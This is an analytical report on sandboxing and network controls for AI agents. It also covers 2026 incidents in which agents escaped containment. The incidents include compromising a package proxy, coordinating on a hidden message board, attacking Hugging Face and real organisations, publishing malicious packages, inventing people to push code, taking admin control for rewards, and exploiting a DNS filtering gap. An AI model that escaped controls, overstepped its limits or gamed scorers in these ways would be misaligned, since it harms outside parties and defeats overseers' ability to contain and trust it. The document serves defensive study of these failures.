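Developers who allow partial network access rarely write an allowlist from scratch. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three settings for Codex in the cloud: an empty list, a list of 71 domains for "common dependencies", or no restriction. The 71 domains include package registries and Linux distributions, but also google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com. Anthropic's preset for Managed Agents is narrower, with 36 exact host names, nearly all of them package registries and code-hosting sites. The default list for Claude Code in the cloud covers package registries, GitHub and cloud companies' development tools. The allowlist that Davidovich and colleagues tested was based on this default list.

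All three lists include GitHub, where anyone can open an account. OpenAI illustrates the danger of internet access with a GitHub issue that asks Codex to run a script, which sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server. The Codex and Managed Agents presets that restrict the network would all block that request, because they don't include the server. But an attacker could rewrite the script to post the message to his own GitHub repository using his own access token, much as the attacker in the Claude Cowork case supplied an Anthropic key.

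Some products also block this route. Codex has an optional setting that allows only read requests, which would stop the post. In Claude Code's cloud version, a separate proxy handles GitHub traffic. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the proxy adds the user's real login outside the sandbox, lets the agent upload code only to the branch it is working on, and refuses GitHub API requests for repositories outside the session.

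A sandbox may also allow hosts that the developer didn't list. Pluto Security found that the limited mode of Managed Agents silently added six hosts for Anthropic's own infrastructure, including the error-reporting service sentry.io. It also found that programs in the sandbox couldn't bypass the proxy by ignoring its settings, and that secrets in Anthropic's vault never entered the sandbox.

Claude Code's cloud version has no store for other secrets, and any command can read the environment variables, so Anthropic tells users not to put keys there. A team whose tests need a key must either skip those tests or ignore the advice. OpenAI's hosted containers handle this better by using placeholder keys, as V7's gateway does.

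### Hawk, an evaluator's version

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, has more reason than most to expect an agent to cause trouble. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes Hawk, the organization's own software for running its tests.

Hawk separates a trusted runner from the agent's sandbox. The runner operates the agent's loop and makes every call to the model, using a short-lived token instead of the model provider's key. The sandbox runs the commands the model writes. It contains no model key and no address for the service that relays model calls, so an agent that took over the sandbox couldn't use METR's account to start more copies of a model. Hawk rejects any test configuration that includes a key.

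By default, the sandbox can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers in the same test. At Hawk's standard level, whoever writes a test can give it network access. At the strict level, the person running the tests sets the allowlist, and Hawk rejects any test configured for internet access if there is no allowlist. The difference matters when an organisation runs tests that other people wrote.

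Most strict sandboxes allow only read requests to listed hosts, with at most one byte of content per request, so agents can copy a project from GitHub but can't upload to it. METR acknowledges that an agent could still put data in a request's address or headers. It also warns that Hawk doesn't yet test a sandbox for escape routes before a run, and tells operators to inspect the final network settings themselves when isolation matters.

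METR also lets a person approve or reject tool calls as they happen. It describes isolation as "the network boundary" and approvals as "the action boundary". Commercial products began with approvals, and their developers have been trying to reduce the number required.

### How readily users approve

By default, Claude Code asks permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

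The figure doesn't prove that users approve by habit, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. Users also refused about one request in 14, so they were reading at least some of them. A better test would mix known harmful commands with ordinary ones and count how many users approve the harmful ones, but Anthropic reports no such test.

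In Anthropic's data, experienced users let Claude Code act without approval roughly twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic cautions that this works only if users notice the trouble, which gets harder as agents write longer scripts and users run several agents at once.

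Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code to reduce permission requests. Commands can run inside the sandbox without a request, and in Anthropic's internal use, requests fell by 84 per cent. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees this figure covers or how it made the comparison. Its engineers' work may suit a sandbox better than work at other companies does.

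### A boundary in place of a question

The safety argument for this change is that someone can set a boundary once, with time to think, and the operating system then applies it to every command. A user who approves "run the tests" can't see everything the test scripts will do, but the sandbox still restricts those scripts and any programs they start.

A rule that blocks a network destination is also more consistent than a user who reviews many commands. Suppose a user catches nine out of ten harmful commands, which is probably an overestimate late in the day. If an agent proposes 20 such commands, and the user has the same independent chance of missing each one, the probability of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88 per cent.

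User approval also fails when the user unknowingly gives the agent an attacker's instructions. Someone may paste in a prompt from a colleague's e-mail without noticing that one step sends out a password file. Anthropic tried this on one of its own employees and concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

Claude Code's sandbox, however, often turns the boundary back into a question. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* sets out the defaults:

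- The user has to switch the sandbox on.
- When a command first needs a new domain, Claude Code asks the user to approve it.
- When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it outside.
- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it.

Sandboxed commands can also read most of the computer by default, including folders where developers keep cloud passwords and SSH keys (the files that log them in to other machines). In 2025, Anthropic promised that a hijacked Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". With the current defaults, that depends on the network rule, which in turn depends on the user who pasted in the malicious prompt refusing access to an unfamiliar domain.

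A company can tighten the sandbox through central settings that block unlisted domains without asking, forbid commands outside the sandbox, hide the key folders, and stop Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. Anthropic notes that even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands. To cover Claude Code's built-in tools and any MCP servers, the user has to run the whole program in a sandbox or container.

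The first version of Claude Cowork was stricter. The whole agent ran in a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop out of the machine because the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

### Fewer questions, fewer checks

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy a project, and it deletes a folder of notes that exists nowhere else. The sandbox permits the deletion because the folder is in the workspace. If the user has chosen to let sandboxed commands run automatically, Claude Code doesn't ask first, because it still asks only about deletions that target critical locations such as the home directory. Under the older system, the user would have had a chance to object.

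Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists agents' mistakes from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. A sandbox that permits connections to the repository and the database wouldn't prevent either mistake.

Of every 100 requests, the 16 that remain are probably the more important ones, since they arise when the agent tries to cross the boundary. A developer who sees only 16 may also read them more carefully. Anthropic's figures don't cover how many harmful actions stay within the boundary, so it is unclear whether this makes up for the 84 requests that disappeared.

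Isolation can also hide an agent from a company's security team. Many companies use software to monitor employees' computers for suspicious behaviour, but it can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

Both vendors now offer a second model that does some of the checking. In Codex, a reviewing agent can handle requests to leave the sandbox, and it refuses those it rates as critical risks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

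Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Classifier's error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |

The 17 per cent miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might miss more often. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

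Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, and "arguably a regression" for those who read each one carefully. When a command needs a new domain in auto mode, the classifier now reviews it instead of the user, so a model known to miss some harmful actions can determine where the sandbox may connect.

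## Incidents in 2026 and what they show

The companies that sell these products also run agents in their own laboratories, often without the products' safeguards. In 2026, some of those agents broke into other people's systems. OpenAI's incident in July is the most useful test of the claims about gateways, because OpenAI had restricted the agents' network much as advocates recommend.

### A usable computer behind a package proxy

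OpenAI described its research environment in an August technical report. Each training or test run had its own container, intended as a usable computer with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Agents fetched software libraries from internal mirrors instead of public registries. The main mirror was a package proxy that OpenAI ran on JFrog's Artifactory software. Some runs could also read web pages through a cache with centrally set rules.

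In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the package proxy, reached the internet and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test, ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, but METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They were unpaid but received free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

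On 1 July, ten days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a talk on sandboxes. According to the technology news site The Stack, he argued for microVMs over containers and gVisor, and warned that an overzealous model might try to take over its machine. The Stack concluded that the proxy, not the sandbox, had been the weak point. OpenAI later reported that two agents had also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, which complicates that conclusion. OpenAI's network controls still blocked one of them from connecting directly to the internet, and that agent got out through the proxy. After the incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all runs in this environment.

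### The permitted service as a target

The package proxy, like any gateway, had to be secure itself. Such a proxy is a large program that stores files, manages accounts and fetches material from the internet on request, and an agent can attack any of these functions.

Fixing the known flaws didn't stop agents from reaching the internet. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over the proxy. It rebuilt the proxy, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the requests that agents could make. The new version came online early on 6 July, but less than 48 hours later agents had reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

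OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully robust and that each security goal needs several independent controls. Two controls that each fail one time in 100 for unrelated reasons will both fail at once only one time in 10,000, but if they rely on the same proxy, one flaw in it can defeat both.

### One service shared by isolated agents

OpenAI gave agents in many runs the same credential for the proxy. The credential let them store files as well as fetch libraries, so one agent could leave a note for another to find without exploiting a security flaw. In the first known message, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone could upload a file it needed for its task.

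By July, the notes had become a message board. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 8 July. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of them used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they all shared one package service that, as METR understands it, was not designed to keep its users apart.

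A rare discovery is much more dangerous when agents can share it. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999<sup>20,000</sup>, or 86 per cent. Probably only a few get out if the agents can't communicate, but if they share a message board, one agent's success can be enough to let them all out.

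OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs when it rebuilt the proxy, but agents started another board on 8 July. According to METR, this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Separate credentials, such as the tokens V7 gives each run, make it easier to trace an agent and cut it off, but they don't isolate agents that can all write to the same place. Isolating them would take a separate proxy for each run, or a shared one that agents can't write to and that hides what other agents have fetched.

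### When the rules make a task impossible

The incidents began during ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access, which made the task impossible. OpenAI had not intended this. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to get through the package proxy, one of the few tools it had. The agent that left the note on 12 May was also missing a file, a protein database that its network rules blocked.

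Training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, although the interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack and found that such probing became more frequent as training went on.

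Gaps in what a gateway supplies therefore create a security risk as well as causing tasks to fail. The earlier estimate for mixed office and coding work was that 2 per cent of tasks needed something the gateway didn't supply. Over 100,000 runs, that would give 2,000 agents a reason to look for another way out. Most might look only for a permitted substitute, as the agents did when Davidovich and colleagues blocked their usual package sites, but a few may attack the gateway.

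ExploitGym had impossible tasks for a different reason, because the software flaws in some of its tasks could not be turned into a working attack even with network access. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow.

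A company that restricts its agents' network access should therefore check that the agents can still do their tasks. It should also let an agent report that it is stuck, and should not score that report lower than completing the task by forbidden means.

### Warnings that didn't stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to act before agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
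|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept their access to the proxy |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After the proxy had failed under the agents' traffic, responders found that agents had administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the proxy and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
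| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly identified its source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats this as a failure to act. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It adds that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages were.

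OpenAI was monitoring the environment to some extent, and the monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but no rule required such an alert to stop the test until someone had shown that it was safe to continue. Before OpenAI published these details, critics had assumed that it wasn't watching. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in an interview quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the vendor LangGuard AI, told The Stack that there appeared to be no monitoring of the environment beyond recordings of the models' output.

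### Whether agents needed the proxy

Keirstead also called the agents' access to a package proxy "entirely unnecessary". In his view, an agent should ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the package it needs in a read-only location. He asked why OpenAI hadn't made outgoing traffic impossible, and said high-security tests commonly put the sandbox behind a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

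A read-only folder would have removed two of the proxy's weaknesses, because agents could not have left notes in it or used it to send requests to the internet. It would also have little effect on performance when the needed libraries are known in advance. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, agents that could reach only their model solved nearly all the coding tasks, and Codex in the cloud installs its libraries before the agent starts.

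The proposal fits training less well. OpenAI trains agents on a wide range of tasks, and people could not answer package requests from tens of thousands of agents at once. If another agent answers them, that agent becomes a new service to attack, although it can be a much simpler one. A folder prepared in advance will also lack some libraries, and agents probed the proxy in May because they were missing resources.

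OpenAI's response suggests that Keirstead was at least partly right. The company first blocked the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory and later removed the product from that environment.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's plan accepts that agents may take over a sandbox or even a whole cluster of machines, and tries to leave them no way out from there. The changes to the environment include:

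- High-risk work gets no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a cached service for specific needs. Other research can use the service too, including for live pages, but only case by case.
- High-risk code runs in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation at the sandbox and an independent one at the cluster.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces every supporting service that agents can still reach.
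- OpenAI's own models regularly attack the environment to check that the restrictions hold.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of models that read agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escape. These monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the work. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued by default. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covers. Companies rarely include this extra computing when they compare sandboxes.

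OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, and staff would still have had to stop the test.

The repairs also delayed model training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research environments.

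### A network left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a security company that works with Anthropic. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. Claude could reach the internet without having to get past a gateway, and it used basic techniques to get into the organisations' systems.

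The false statement about the network made matters worse, because Claude took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. In four runs, a fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It recognised in each run that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

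Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and contrasts them with OpenAI's incidents, in which agents broke through a barrier. This interpretation favours Anthropic, though Anthropic also says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wants.

The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. A simple test of whether the sandbox could reach an outside address would have revealed the open connection before the first run.

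OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, again because the site had the same name as a fictional target and the network was open. Companies that hire others to run their agents should therefore test the network restrictions themselves.

### A network left open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, opened the network deliberately so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

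Mythos 5 acted outside its limits 17 times, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. The agents did target third parties, which makes this the clearest case of isolation protecting the host but not the outside world.

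Agents also made contact without a shared package proxy. One left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's model had left in public. An allowlist that includes GitHub would permit the same exchange unless the sandbox also blocks writing, as most of METR's strict sandboxes do.

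AISI offers several explanations: the task was hard, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

A mirror with the necessary tools would probably have met the need for downloads and blocked most of these actions, which depended on creating accounts, posting messages or contacting people. AISI plans finer network controls for these tests and now requires a reason for any internet access. It also plans to monitor tests as they run, because its general security system did not raise the alarm until 28 July, three days after the activity began. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

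### A gap in September

OpenAI's stricter environment failed during a training run on 20 September, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post and was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it looked for other routes and found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of name lookups, which it used to question a public chatbot. V7 blocks name lookups from its sandboxes partly to prevent this.

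This was an ordinary research task, unlike ExploitGym. The agent confirmed that the route worked, then sent 18 questions. In 14 of them it included clues from the task, and in the other four it asked how to reach more of the web.

OpenAI had assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. A human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. The scoring system had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, but this didn't prevent it.

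OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the escape. In August it had promised two layers for high-risk work, so either that change had not been applied to this run or it did not close the gap.

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement of the pause came within hours of another disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and OpenAI's own explanation both link the pause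 to the escape of 20 September.

### How far the incidents generalise

| Case | Network | What agents had to overcome | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Package proxy | Previously unknown flaws in the proxy | Alerts, first acted on fully after the break-in |
| Anthropic, from April | Open by mistake | Nothing | Review of old runs |
| AISI, July | Open by design | Nothing | Alert after three days |
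| OpenAI, September | Stored copy of the web | A gap in the filtering | Alert, followed by a slow manual stop |

The contrast is some evidence that gateways help. On open networks, agents reached strangers using ordinary accounts and basic techniques. OpenAI's agents needed previously unknown flaws to get out, so a less capable agent would probably have stayed inside the sandbox. But the September gap was a configuration error, which took far less skill to find.

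These agents also lacked safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI ran their cybersecurity tests without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software from one of its products, and agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell more than 100-fold in preliminary tests. (OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one place in its report and Codex in another.) The reviewing agent in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI has an interest in these results, and no outsider has reported repeating them.

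The model that led the July attack was unusual as well. OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards, also took part. A company that runs a weaker model on sales data faces a smaller risk today, but models improve quickly, and a gateway may stay in place for years.

Nobody has published how many restricted runs passed without incident, so a company can't use the July case to work out whether an agent behind a gateway gets out once in a thousand runs or once in ten million. METR's figures are the closest available. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6 per cent used the main message board and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack. But those figures describe one test over a few days, with a vulnerable proxy and many impossible tasks.

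The counts from open networks can't fill the gap. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. Both sets of runs had a route to the internet, but the rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, probably because the models, tasks and definitions differed so much. AISI's runs also weren't independent, since later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

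OpenAI is well placed to supply the missing number because it has reviewed millions of runs for signs of misbehaviour. It could report how many runs had a restricted network, how many of those tried to get around the restriction, and how many succeeded. It would also need to check runs that appear normal, because Anthropic's six had appeared normal for up to three months.
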